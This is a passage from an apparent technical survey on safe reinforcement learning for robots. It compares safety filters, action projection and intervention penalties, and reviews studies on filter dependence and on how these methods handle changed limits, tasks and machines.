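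The proof compares two versions of the same problem. In one, the agent may choose only safe actions. In the other, it may request anything, and the filter decides what the machine does. Let F(s, a) stand for the action that the filter carries out when the agent requests a in state s. The best long-run reward V in the filtered version satisfies

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, F(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

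where s′ is the state that follows the filtered action. The filter turns every unsafe request into a safe action and leaves safe requests unchanged. As a runs through all possible requests, F(s, a) therefore runs through exactly the safe actions, and the maximum is the same as if the agent could choose only from those. Both versions have the same equation, and because γ is less than 1, that equation has only one solution.

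Suppose, for example, that the cart is 11.2 m from the wall, and that coasting is worth 5 in the long run, braking gently 4 and braking hard 2. If a filter replaces unsafe requests with hard braking, a request to speed up is also worth 2, so coasting is still the best of the four possible requests.

If the filter is too strict and also blocks coasting, the best available value falls from 5 to 4, and training cannot recover the difference. The theorem therefore requires the filter to be perfect, not just safe. The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter do not change over time. The trained policy must run behind the same filter when deployed.

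The theorem shows that an algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this kind will also converge on the filtered one, provided it still explores enough. It doesn't cover how long training takes or compare filtered agents with agents that are free to break the limits, which may earn more reward by doing so.

### Filters in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues then tested filters on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding walls. In the other it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing the walls. The car's sensors gave it 72 readings in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for a filter that stores the safe set on a grid.

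The researchers instead trained a fallback policy to avoid collisions and a network to estimate how safe each state was. They used these to build two filters. The simulation-based filter accepted an action only if the fallback policy could then bring the car almost to a standstill within 100 simulated steps without a collision. The learned filter used only the network's estimate.

The researchers paired both filters with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. For comparison, they also trained agents using constrained policy optimisation and using SAC without a filter, where any violation ended the episode. They trained each method five times per task, with runs of 100,000 steps for reaching the goal and 150,000 for circling.

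The simulation-based filter allowed no violations in any run. The learned filter allowed some because of errors in its network, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On the goal task, agents trained with either filter earned about the same final reward as unfiltered SAC. On the circling task, the simulation-based filter led to faster learning and a clearly higher final reward than any other method. Constrained policy optimisation lagged behind on both tasks. With more training, it caught up on the goal task but still earned less reward than the simulation-based filter on the circling task.

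These results leave out the training needed to build the filter. The fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the agent had for the goal task, and the violation counts cover only the agent's training. When those steps are included, the filtered agents did not learn a single task from less experience. A designer can reuse the filter for other tasks on the same machine as long as the dangers stay the same, so the total training per task may fall.

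Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The learned one was sometimes unsafe, and the simulation-based one could block safe actions because it relied on its own fallback policy. The experiments suggest that a filter can be somewhat imperfect without noticeably reducing performance, at least on two fairly simple tasks.

### When different requests have the same result

A filter can leave the best policy available and still make it hard to find. Suppose the cart is again 11.2 m from the wall, coasting is the best action, and the agent currently requests 2 m/s². Projection reduces this request to 0.97, and does the same to requests for 1.5 and 1, so all three produce the same movement and the same reward. If the agent tries a slightly smaller request, its reward doesn't change, so it gets no signal that it should coast.

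Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. It matters most for algorithms that train a second network, the critic, to estimate the long-run reward for each action, and then move the policy's action in the direction that raises this estimate. If the critic is accurate, its estimate is the same for all requests above 0.97, so the algorithm has no direction in which to move them.

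With more than one action, projection removes only part of the information. Suppose two motors share a power supply, and their combined power must not exceed 10. Projection changes a request for 8 and 6 to the nearest permitted point, which is 6 and 4. A request for 9 and 7 also becomes 6 and 4, so the agent cannot learn from the reward that it is asking for too much in total. But a request for 9 and 6 becomes 6.5 and 3.5, so the agent can still learn how to divide the power between the motors.

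Aliasing does no harm if the projection lands on the best safe action. For example, if the cart should accelerate as hard as the limit allows, a request for 2 m/s² gives the right result. Aliasing causes problems when the best action lies further inside the safe range.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a single state of a simulated quadrotor, where the best action was safe. Without a filter, 50 updates along the critic's gradient brought the policy to that action. With projection, the policy stopped at an unsafe action, which the filter corrected to a safe but suboptimal one.

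Replacement also causes aliasing, because every unsafe request leads to the same backup action or the same random choice among safe ones. But if the replacement is worse than what the agent could have chosen itself, the value drops at the edge of the safe range, which does not happen with projection. An agent that sometimes tries actions on both sides of the edge can learn from this drop.

### Filtering in the environment or in the policy

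A programmer can make a projection part of the environment or the last step of the agent's policy. If it is part of the environment, the agent sends out its request, and the learning algorithm has no information about the projection except the results. The critic evaluates only safe actions when the projection is part of the policy. The machine does the same thing in both cases, but the learning calculations can differ.

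When the projection is part of the policy, the algorithm uses the chain rule to work out how to adjust the policy's parameters:

change in value = (critic's slope at the executed action) × (change in executed action per change in request) × (change in request)

The critic may now correctly rate coasting above accelerating at 0.97. But as long as the agent requests more than 0.97, a small change in the request does not change the executed action, so the middle factor is zero and so is the whole product.

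When the projection is part of the environment, the critic's estimate is flat only if the critic is accurate. In practice the critic is approximate, and its errors may leave a slight slope that happens to lead back to the safe range. The zero in the chain rule is exact, so errors in the critic cannot remove it.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same for both designs, and that some algorithms, such as A2C, learn identically in either case. A2C chooses actions at random from a probability curve and judges them by whether the results were better than expected in that state. It never calculates a slope through the action, so where the projection happens doesn't matter.

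They tested A2C and TD3, which follows the critic's slope, unlike A2C, on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. Each setting had seven training runs. A2C performed the same with both designs, as expected from the proof. With TD3, the two designs performed similarly on the pendulum, but placing the projection in the environment worked clearly better on the other three tasks. Several runs with the projection in the policy never converged.

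An intervention penalty can restore the missing slope if it grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w × (request − executed action)²

With w = 1, a request for 2 m/s² has a penalty of about 1.06 and a request for 1.5 m/s² has a penalty of about 0.28, so the agent now gains by asking for less. A constant penalty would be the same for both requests and leave the reward flat above 0.97 m/s². Markgraf and colleagues note that in earlier work, including experiments with real quadrotors, agents often did better with proportional penalties than with constant ones or none.

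When the projection is part of the policy, the penalty has to enter the calculation differently. The simplest method adds the squared correction directly to the training loss. This pulls the request back to the edge of the safe range but no further, because the correction is zero there. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a separate critic to predict all future penalties. The policy can then move further inside the safe range, towards actions that make later interventions less likely.

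Both methods fixed the convergence problems with TD3. When the better of the two was used on each task, placing the projection in the policy matched or beat placing it in the environment with a penalty, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The comparison uses the best of four penalty weights for each method. On the pendulum, some of the larger weights made agents with the projection in the environment perform much worse.

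### Removing the filter and its penalty

An agent might learn well without a filter if its reward already favours stable behaviour. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, tested this on agents that chose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication and computing, but the machine may drift out of control between commands.

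The reward encouraged stability by falling as the machine moved away from its resting point, and it included a bonus for waiting longer. Before each command took effect, a filter predicted the machine's tilt at the next update. If the predicted tilt was too large, a conventional controller took over with the shortest possible wait, and the agent received a penalty of 100.

The researchers then retrained the agents without the filter or its penalty but kept the stability term. The table gives the average wait between commands over three training runs.

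| Machine | With filter and penalty | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

The agents without a filter also controlled the machines less well. A measure of how far the machine strayed sideways roughly doubled for the cart and tripled for the quadrotor. The stability term alone therefore did not replace the filter and its penalty, but this test cannot separate the effects of those two.

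Haroon and colleagues came closer to separating them in another experiment, where they kept the filter's prediction but used it only to penalise the agent, with a multiplier that rose when violations were too frequent. The best of these agents waited 21% to 52% less than those with the filter, and on the quadrotor the violation rate reached 35%. The researchers suggest that a penalty makes an agent choose shorter waits to reduce its risk, whereas a filter lets it commit to long ones because the backup will catch its mistakes.

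The filter did not help every algorithm. With PPO, the best agent on the pendulum waited about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 seconds for the algorithm in the main experiments. Some PPO agents settled on the shortest wait, and others kept triggering the filter. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to the penalties being large but rare, because algorithms that store and reuse old experience can learn from such penalties more easily.

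The results differed again when the researchers used SAC to train a quadrotor that could move in all three dimensions. Removing the filter and penalty barely changed how long the agent waited (0.310 seconds instead of 0.302), but roughly doubled one measure of its tilt. The agent with a multiplier waited just as long and had no violations. The filter never had to intervene after the filtered agent was trained, so a good penalty could achieve the same result. Haroon and colleagues think the randomness SAC encourages in its policies kept the agent away from the limit.

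### Why the results differ

Oh and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Markgraf and colleagues' results on aliasing. The theorem shows that the best safe policy is still achievable with a perfect filter, but aliasing can prevent a particular algorithm from finding it. Oh and colleagues used SAC, which samples its actions from a probability distribution. Even if the average request is above the limit, some requests fall below it, and the agent can learn from those. TD3 improves a single action per state and can get stuck if that action lies in the flat region.

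The number of bad options also matters. On the largest strategy map, a mask kept the agent from trying 287 wrong squares for every right one. Oh and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their simulation-based filter sped up learning on the circling task but not on the goal task. Driving fast around a circle close to the walls leads to many unsafe attempts, all of which the filter blocks. The shortest path to a goal often avoids the obstacles, so the filter had less to block.

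An intervention penalty and a filter also work better together than their separate performance suggests. The filter stops the agent from gaining anything by breaking the limit, so even a small penalty makes a safe request better than an unsafe request with the same result. In theory, a large penalty does no harm either, because the best safe policy can request safe actions directly, never incur the penalty, and so remain the best.

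In practice, a large penalty can still hurt the agent's performance while it is learning, because the agent's requests vary. Suppose the cart's agent draws its requests from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 17% of them will exceed 0.97 and incur the penalty. To reduce that to 1% without narrowing the curve, the agent would have to move the mean to about −1.36, which means braking when it should be coasting. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, the agent can coast and almost never trigger the filter.

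This may partly explain why the penalty slightly reduced A2C's performance on Markgraf and colleagues' obstacle task, though it helped on the other three. The shortest route passed close to the obstacles, so the agent had to work near the limit, where random variation triggers the filter most often. A2C had also done well on that task without a penalty, so it had little room to improve.

Adding an intervention penalty to a filter is therefore less risky than relying on a penalty alone. The filter still prevents violations if the penalty's weight is too low. If the weight is too high, the agent may become too cautious or stop trying, but the designer can detect this by training once without the penalty and comparing the task rewards.

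## Does an agent trained behind a hard limit learn to respect it?

An agent can train behind a safety filter without ever violating the limit and still break it as soon as the filter is gone. In the earlier example, projection cut the agent's request for 2 m/s² to 0.97 m/s² when the cart was 11.2 m from the wall. If the agent makes the same request without the filter, one step later the cart will be too close to the wall to stop in time.

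In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) give two reasons why training may not prevent this. The filter hides the consequences of unsafe requests, so the learning algorithm can rate them too highly. This is the aliasing problem that Markgraf and colleagues analysed. The filter also keeps the machine away from near-collisions, so the agent has no experience of getting out of one.

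An agent has filter dependence if it behaves safely or succeeds only while its filter is active. For example, the strategy-game agents went back to choosing invalid units when their mask was removed. To test for dependence, researchers run the same policy with the filter on and then off.

### 880 agents, with the filter on and off

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran this test on 880 agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. In the other two, one in two dimensions and one in three, a simulated spacecraft had to dock with another. It started at rest 100 to 150 m away and had to come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s, while obeying a speed limit that fell from about 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m.

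Hamilton and colleagues trained agents in five ways: with no protection, with a penalty for violations, with a filter, with a filter and a penalty whenever it intervened, or with a filter whose corrections were recorded as the agent's own actions. They used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. For docking, they also compared four filters, which either replaced unsafe actions or projected them onto safe ones, and found the safe set either from a formula or by simulating a backup controller. They trained ten agents for each combination and tested each agent 100 times.

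The table shows docking results for PPO and the filter that simulates a backup and switches to it when necessary. The last column gives the average number of steps per test on which the spacecraft broke a speed limit when the filter was off.

| Task | Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over the limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | Filter | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| 2D | Filter and intervention penalty | 73% | 46% | 148 |
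| 2D | Penalty only | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| 3D | Filter | 50% | 44% | 152 |
| 3D | Filter and intervention penalty | 89% | 92% | 1 |
| 3D | Penalty only | 81% | 79% | 1 |

Agents depended heavily on the filter in the 2D task, and the intervention penalty did not eliminate that dependence. In the 3D task, agents trained with the penalty docked as often without the filter as with it. Results also varied a lot between training runs with the same settings. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence, but that which agents become dependent is a matter of chance.

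The size of the penalty may explain part of the difference between the two tasks. The penalty was only 0.001 for each step on which the filter intervened, but at least 0.1 for breaking the speed limit. The 2D agents triggered the filter about 108 times per test, which lowered their score by roughly 0.11, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. In the 3D task, agents trained with the filter alone averaged a score of −33 even with the filter on. Only speeding penalties could have lowered the score that far, so the 3D filter apparently let some speeding through. If so, agents trained with penalties would have incurred the larger speeding penalty during training and learned from it. Hamilton and colleagues did not vary the size of the penalty, so this explanation is a guess.

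An agent can also depend on its filter for safety but not for success. Agents trained without an intervention penalty behind a different 2D filter, which used a formula and a backup controller, docked 85% of the time with the filter on and 83% with it off. But with the filter off, the spacecraft exceeded its speed limit on 155 of about 230 steps, so a designer who looked only at docking would have missed the dependence.

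Nearly all the pendulum agents kept the pendulum up for the full 200 steps with or without the filter. Here too, the task reward already favours staying far from the limit. The exceptions were the PPO agents with corrected actions, which kept the pendulum up with the filter but lost the pendulum after about 65 steps on average without it.

A designer can look for signs of dependence by counting how often the filter intervenes after training, without switching it off on a real machine. In the 2D task above, the filter intervened less than once per test on agents trained with only a penalty, compared with 108 times on the dependent ones. But a high count does not prove dependence, because some projection filters start correcting before the machine reaches the limit and so also change actions that would have done no harm. One such filter intervened about 135 times per test on penalty-only agents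 that broke the limit on only about one step without it.

### Why plain penalties came out best

Hamilton and colleagues rated a plain penalty as the most effective way to train, and a filter with an intervention penalty as the best choice if training itself has to be safe. They judged each method by how well its agents performed without a filter, so any dependence on the filter counted against the method. They used learning speed to break ties.

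The ranking can change if the filter will stay on. With the formula-based 2D projection filter, agents trained with the filter and an intervention penalty docked in 93% of tests with the filter on, taking 512 steps on average. Penalty-only agents behind the same filter docked in 68% and took 794 steps. The first group had apparently learned to use the filter well during training.

The results are mixed even when agents are tested without a filter. In several PPO comparisons, agents trained with a filter and an intervention penalty did better than penalty-only agents. With SAC, penalty-only agents did better, but SAC agents almost never docked under any method, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the reward values had been chosen with PPO in mind. Chance also had a large effect. Hamilton and colleagues trained a new group of penalty-only agents for each of the four filter comparisons. None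 of these groups trained with a filter, yet they docked in 68%, 69%, 76% and 93% of the 2D tests without one. A gap of 10 or 15 percentage points between two methods therefore means little on its own.

The evidence is firmer that penalties taught PPO agents to obey the speed limit. In all eight PPO docking comparisons, when tested without a filter, agents trained with only a penalty broke the limit on about one step per test, while agents trained with only a filter broke it on 90 or more.

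Hamilton and colleagues also criticise how researchers usually test safe-learning methods. When they tried to reproduce published results with the original code, they found that the comparisons favoured the safe methods. Some gave only the safe agents easier starting positions. Some let the simulation continue after a crash, so the ordinary agents also had to learn to recover from situations that would have ended a real mission. Others tuned the safe method but left the ordinary one at its default settings. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They add that many papers report a single training run, which lets researchers pick a lucky one, and they cite work recommending at least five. They do not name the studies they tried to reproduce, so readers cannot check how typical these were.

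### Adding a limit after training

A designer might instead train an agent without the limit and add it when the machine goes into service. But the agent may have learned to rely on actions that the limit now blocks.

*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated warehouse robot that collected and delivered items while avoiding a forklift. The robot had learned controllers for moving, grasping and placing, and a behaviour tree (a set of conditions) determined which one ran at each moment. The constraints blocked actions that would undo an earlier step, such as letting go of an item on the way, or bring the robot too close to the forklift. A network trained on recorded experience estimated which actions to block.

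Each row of the table covers 1,000 tests in a layout that the controllers had not seen in training.

| Training | Constraints in the tests | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Lost hold of the item at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | No | 78% | 3% | 55% |
| No constraints | Yes | 44% | 31% | 0.2% |
| Penalty | No | 83% | 1% | 14% |
| Penalty | Yes | 82% | 1% | 1% |
| With constraints | Yes | 93% | 0% | 0% |

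Adding the constraints late stopped the robot from losing items, but it nearly halved the success rate of the controllers that had trained without them. Rietz and colleagues explain that a placing controller may have learned to finish its job by dropping the item from an unsafe height. Once the mask blocks this, the controller has learned no other way to finish and runs out of time. The success rate of the controllers trained with penalties barely fell, presumably because they already avoided most of the forbidden actions.

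Training with the constraints also made learning faster. The placing controller needed about 13 million steps of experience instead of 22 million, because it never had to explore actions that released the item too early. But the constraints depended on the accuracy of the network behind them. Even the best controllers came too close to the forklift in 19% of tests, compared with 38% for the unconstrained ones, so this mask was not strictly a hard limit.

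In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the same effect in a contest between two simulated four-legged robots. Each robot tried to reach the other's end of a small field, and it lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers trained robots with four ordinary safe-learning methods and then added a filter. The share of games without a violation rose for every method, by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates changed by less than 8 points in either direction.

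In a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter after training did more harm. Robots trained by ending the episode at each violation won 68% of games without the filter and 46% with it, and they were no safer. Robots trained with a multiplier won about 50% of games with the filter, down from 63%, but their share of violation-free games rose from 68% to 76%. Wu and colleagues explain that robots trained without a filter keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter interrupts them repeatedly.

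### Keeping the filter

Researchers disagree about whether it matters that a policy depends on its filter. Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with the same filter, as their theorem requires. On this view, the policy is one part of a controller, so testing it without the filter means testing an incomplete system.

Wu and colleagues have the most direct evidence for this approach. They trained robots for the same contests with the filter on from the start and left it on during the games. These robots won about 77% of games in both contests, more than any other method, and 88% to 90% of their games were free of violations. On real hardware, against a human opponent, the robot reached the line in 7 of 10 attacks and held the opponent off until time ran out in 7 of 10 defences. The best of the other methods succeeded in 5 attacks and 6 defences.

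Wu and colleagues noticed that feints and sudden turns appeared earlier in training with the filter than without it. They think this happened because the filter braked or steadied the robot near danger, so the policy could experiment with tactics. This is a reason to accept some dependence on the filter if it is certain to be there, since the agent can then learn to play closer to the limit. They report no results for these robots playing without the filter, so it is unclear how dependent the policies became.

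In *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid also trained through a filter that stayed on afterwards. While walking near a region it had to avoid, the robot had a safety rate of 99.95% and earned 97% of the reward it could earn without a filter. Zhang and colleagues point out that a filter makes the smallest change to the current action, which may not be the change that harms task performance least in the long run. Only a policy trained through the filter can take this into account.

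### Training with a filter and running without one

Other researchers want the policy to be safe by itself, because the filter may be unavailable or unreliable. It may receive bad measurements, have a model that does not cover the current state, or need more computing power than the machine has. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanoid robots have little computing time to spare at each step and that noisy state estimates make a filter hard to use on real hardware.

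They therefore use the filter only in training, together with a penalty in two parts. One part grows with the amount by which the agent's request breaks the control barrier rule. The other depends on the distance between the request and the filter's correction:

penalty = 1 − exp(−‖request − correction‖² / σ²)

This penalty is zero if the filter changes nothing, and it never exceeds 1, however large the correction. The designer chooses σ, which sets how quickly the penalty rises.

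Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives the success rate in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Agents trained with only a filter did worse without it than agents that had never had any protection. Adding a penalty during training removed most of this dependence on the filter. But the filter added almost nothing to what the agent had learned by the end of training, since the results with both (92.7%) and with the penalty alone (91.9%) are too close to tell apart in 1,000 tests. The gap was larger when the researchers trained and tested the agents with random disturbances, at 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the penalty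 alone. The filter helped mainly during training, when it prevented violations and made learning faster. Keeping it on afterward would also have removed most of the remaining failures.

Yang and colleagues then took policies trained with both the filter and the penalty and ran them on a real humanoid robot without the filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when its operator's commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high, which a policy trained without the filter and penalty could not do. The paper gives no failure rate for these demonstrations.

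For teams of robots, the time the filter takes to compute is a stronger reason to remove it. A filter that coordinates a whole team needs every robot's position and proposed action, and the number of pairs it has to keep apart grows with the square of the team's size. Gadipudi and colleagues found that the filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step for 20 robots, a third of the time available, while a learned policy took 0.6 milliseconds on each robot and needed no communication.

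Their method avoids overrating unsafe requests by learning only from the actions that the robots carried out. To fill in the missing experience, it generates artificial near-collisions, computes the filter's response to each one and trains the policy to imitate that response. The simulated robots never have to enter these situations in training.

The researchers removed these parts one at a time in their hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles. An ordinary SAC policy trained behind the filter reached all its goals but collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. Learning only from executed actions reduced this to 8%, and adding imitation of the filter reduced it to zero. Adding imitation to ordinary SAC also eliminated collisions, so imitation contributed most to preventing them.

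Policies that sensed only nearby objects had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes across all their settings. If every episode was equally risky, the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 600. In 17 of 18 real flights with three or five small drones, every drone reached its goal without contact. The policies were less reliable in larger teams. Those trained with three robots collided in 3.3% of episodes when tested with 20 robots at random starting positions.

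Gadipudi and colleagues also compared their method with CBF-RL. With several robots that controlled their acceleration, the CBF-RL policies collided in 23% to 67% of episodes, depending on the setting. Gadipudi and colleagues built their own version of CBF-RL on SAC, whereas Yang and colleagues had used PPO and a single robot. A penalty that works for one robot may therefore not be enough for a team, but the change of algorithm may partly explain the result.

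The method comes with a proof of how far a policy can stray without its filter. For a robot that sets its speed directly, the barrier rule lets the safety margin h shrink no faster than αh. If the policy exceeds that rate by at most ν, and the robot starts inside the safe region, then at every later time

h ≥ −ν/α

With α = 1 per second and an error of at most 0.05 m/s, the robot can cross the edge of the region by at most 5 cm, however long it runs. If the designer drew that edge 10 cm from the obstacle, the robot will not hit it.

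The proof holds only if the policy's error is bounded in every state the robot visits, but training measures only the average error over states that the designers chose to sample. Gadipudi and colleagues use this average to bound the chance of a collision, assuming that the samples cover the states met in operation. Removing the filter does not avoid the problem of unforeseen states, which can also make a filter fail. For robots that control their acceleration, including the drones in the flights, the theoretical error can use up most of the margin, so the researchers relied on tests instead.

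## Which approach holds up when the limit, the task or the machine changes?

Conditions in use rarely stay the same as in training. A factory may lower a robot's speed limit, give the robot a different job or have it carry heavier parts. The braking cart shows why these changes affect filters and penalties differently. Its filter allows only states in which

d ≥ v²/(2B)

In this formula, the limit determines d, the distance to the wall, and the machine determines B, the deceleration its brakes can deliver. The formula does not depend on the task. Training with a penalty fits a single network to the limit, the machine and the task together, so a designer cannot change one of them separately.

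| What changes | What a filter needs | What a penalty-trained policy needs |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | The new value, and sometimes a new safe set | Retraining, unless it trained with many limits |
| The task | Usually nothing, though the agent behind it has to learn the task | Retraining, often with a new penalty weight |
| The machine or its surroundings | A new model or a wider margin | Retraining, unless it trained under varied conditions |

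### A new limit

If the cart must now stop 1 m short of the wall, the filter subtracts 1 from d, and a cart moving at 10 m/s has to start braking 11 m from the wall instead of 10 m. The change takes effect at the next step. Changing the limit on a torque clip is just as easy.

Other filters take more work to update. Reachability analysis starts from the distance to the limit, so a new limit means repeating the calculation. That takes milliseconds for a small system but is impractical for a large one. A neural network that approximates the safe set needs retraining when the limit changes, unless the limit was one of its inputs.

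A policy trained with a multiplier has the same problem, because it learned to meet one limit. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a policy that takes the desired total cost as an input. It learns from recorded runs with different costs, so a designer can ask for a cost of 10 instead of 25 without retraining. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does the same for agents that learn by trial and error, and its policies adapted to limits they had not been trained on.

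However, nothing forces such a policy to keep to the number it receives. In the harder tasks of *GAS* (2026), the decision transformer exceeded tight budgets and was too cautious with loose ones. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) enforces the limit more directly by adding the remaining budget to the state and calculating in advance, for every possible remainder, whether the agent can still finish without exceeding the budget. If 3 units are left, the program removes any action after which the agent would need at least 4. Because this calculation does not involve the reward, a designer can change the budget by changing the number the agent starts with.

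Correcting a policy to meet a limit it never trained with can also make it worse at its task. *CS-Pi* (2026) considers robot policies that produce short sequences of movements, with limits that are set only once the robot is in use. The nearest safe movement may be one the policy would almost never produce, and so may not be useful for the task. Drawing movements from the policy until one is safe can take too long. If only one draw in 10,000 is safe, it takes 10,000 draws on average. *CS-Pi* therefore searches for movements that are both safe and likely under the policy.

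### Changing the range of the controls

A penalty's settings may also stop working when a limit changes. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic*, tested this on simulated quadrotors that had to follow a circle or an ellipse. They limited how far the agent could move the controls from the commands planned for the path, and varied that limit from 0.35 to 2 times its normal range.

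Their penalty is part of the training loss, not the reward. It uses a quantity W that grows as the drone strays from its path. A simple version penalises any command that fails to reduce W by a fixed fraction at each step. If the control range is narrow, there may be no such command, and the agent then incurs a penalty whatever it does. Kushwaha and Biron therefore set the target for the next value of W to

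max(the fixed-fraction target, the best value that an available command can reach + a small allowance)

Suppose W is 100 and the simple version sets a target of 99, but the best available command can only lower W to 99.5. The attainable target would be about 99.6, which the agent can meet. On the circle, the agent couldn't reach the simple target in 12% of states with the widest range and 80% with the narrowest. Even at the normal range, the simple version's multiplier climbed to about 15 and stayed there. With the attainable target, the multiplier averaged at most 0.14 in any phase of training.

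Agents with the new penalty scored higher than ordinary SAC in all seven combinations of task and control range. In the narrowest range for each of the two tasks, ordinary SAC failed in 82% and 88% of test flights by leaving the permitted flight conditions, while the penalised agents failed in 1% and 20%. Another method pulled the agent's commands towards those of a conventional controller, with a weight chosen at the normal range. On the circle task, with the widest control range, this method failed in 46% of flights. Choosing a new weight for that range reduced the failure rate to 8%.

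One set of penalty settings worked across several limits, but Kushwaha and Biron retrained every agent at each range, so the experiment does not show that a trained policy can handle a new limit. The simulator also clipped every command to the permitted range, so the limit was hard throughout. In earlier versions of the paper, Kushwaha and Biron called a hard constraint essential to the method, but they withdrew that claim after repeating the experiments.

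### A new task

A filter built for one task can protect a machine during another task if the dangers stay the same, but a penalty weight may not carry over, because the designer chose it to balance the old reward.

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse a version of this problem in which a program infers a limit by watching an expert. The program can express the limit as a correction to the reward, which works like a penalty, or as a separate cost with a budget. Suppose a short cut through a restricted area has a reward of 5, and the expert never takes it. A correction of −6 explains why. But if the reward rises to 10 in a new task, an agent with the same correction gains 4 by taking the short cut. If the short cut instead has a separate cost and the budget is zero, it stays forbidden at any reward.

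Yue and colleagues prove that changes in the reward or in the environment's dynamics can cancel out a correction in this way. The separate cost keeps the agent safe wherever the dangerous situations of the two tasks overlap. But learning it takes more data, and their bound on the number of samples is larger by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The expert's behaviour also reveals a limit only where breaking it would have earned the expert more reward. If the old task gave the expert no reason to enter a second restricted area, the program cannot infer that the area is off limits, and a new task may give the agent a reason to go there.

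A budget may also need to change when the task does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) used a cost budget of 20 for six simulated tasks. Agents trained with a multiplier earned a reward of about 23.5 when they had to reach goals, but only 1.8 when they had to push an object and 2.6 when they had to press buttons. According to the paper, performance collapsed on the last two tasks, which made the methods impossible to tell apart.

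Several experiments have reused safety knowledge from one task in another. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a network to judge safety on one set of tasks, then used it to restrict an agent learning new ones. In tests on simulated navigation, a walking robot and a robot hand, the agents fell or dropped objects far less often than with earlier methods and learned faster. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), knowledge from a button-pressing task helped a simulated robot satisfy its limits sooner in a goal-reaching task. Training that knowledge further on the new task helped more, so it had not transferred perfectly.

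Learned filters may be unreliable for actions that a new task makes common. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a robot handling a bag. If the filter's network is trained only on a cautious policy's actions, its training data may include no examples of the bag being grasped or dragged along a table, which the filter has to evaluate once the robot is given a task.

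A filter can also become less safe when its training data changes. The humanoid filter FAITH normally learns partly from runs in which a backup policy takes over. When Zhang and colleagues replaced those runs with ordinary filtered ones, the share of safe runs on a small test problem fell from 100% to 84%. They also tested a filter trained on the full data with a newly trained policy on a simulated car. The new policy scored 18.5 instead of 19.2 and was still safe in every run. The task was the same, so this shows only that the filter did not depend on one particular policy.

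### One filter for five robots

In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested whether a single filter could protect different robots. They used five simulated two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls and placing bread in a basket. They added an obstacle to each scene but left it out of the planner that chose the robots' movements. The filter used a description of each robot's links and joints to estimate whether a movement was safe.

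The researchers trained each version of the filter on four of the five robots and tested it on all five. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision.

| Robot | No filter | Filter trained on four robots including this one | Filter trained only on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
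| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |

The filter reduced the average collision rate from 64.1% to 39.8% on robots it had trained on and to 49.8% on robots it hadn't. The Franka arms were the hardest case because they have seven joints each, while the others have six. On the Piper, a filter that had not trained on that robot made collisions more common. Two robots did slightly better with a filter that had never trained on them than with one that had, which suggests that chance differences between training runs affected the results.

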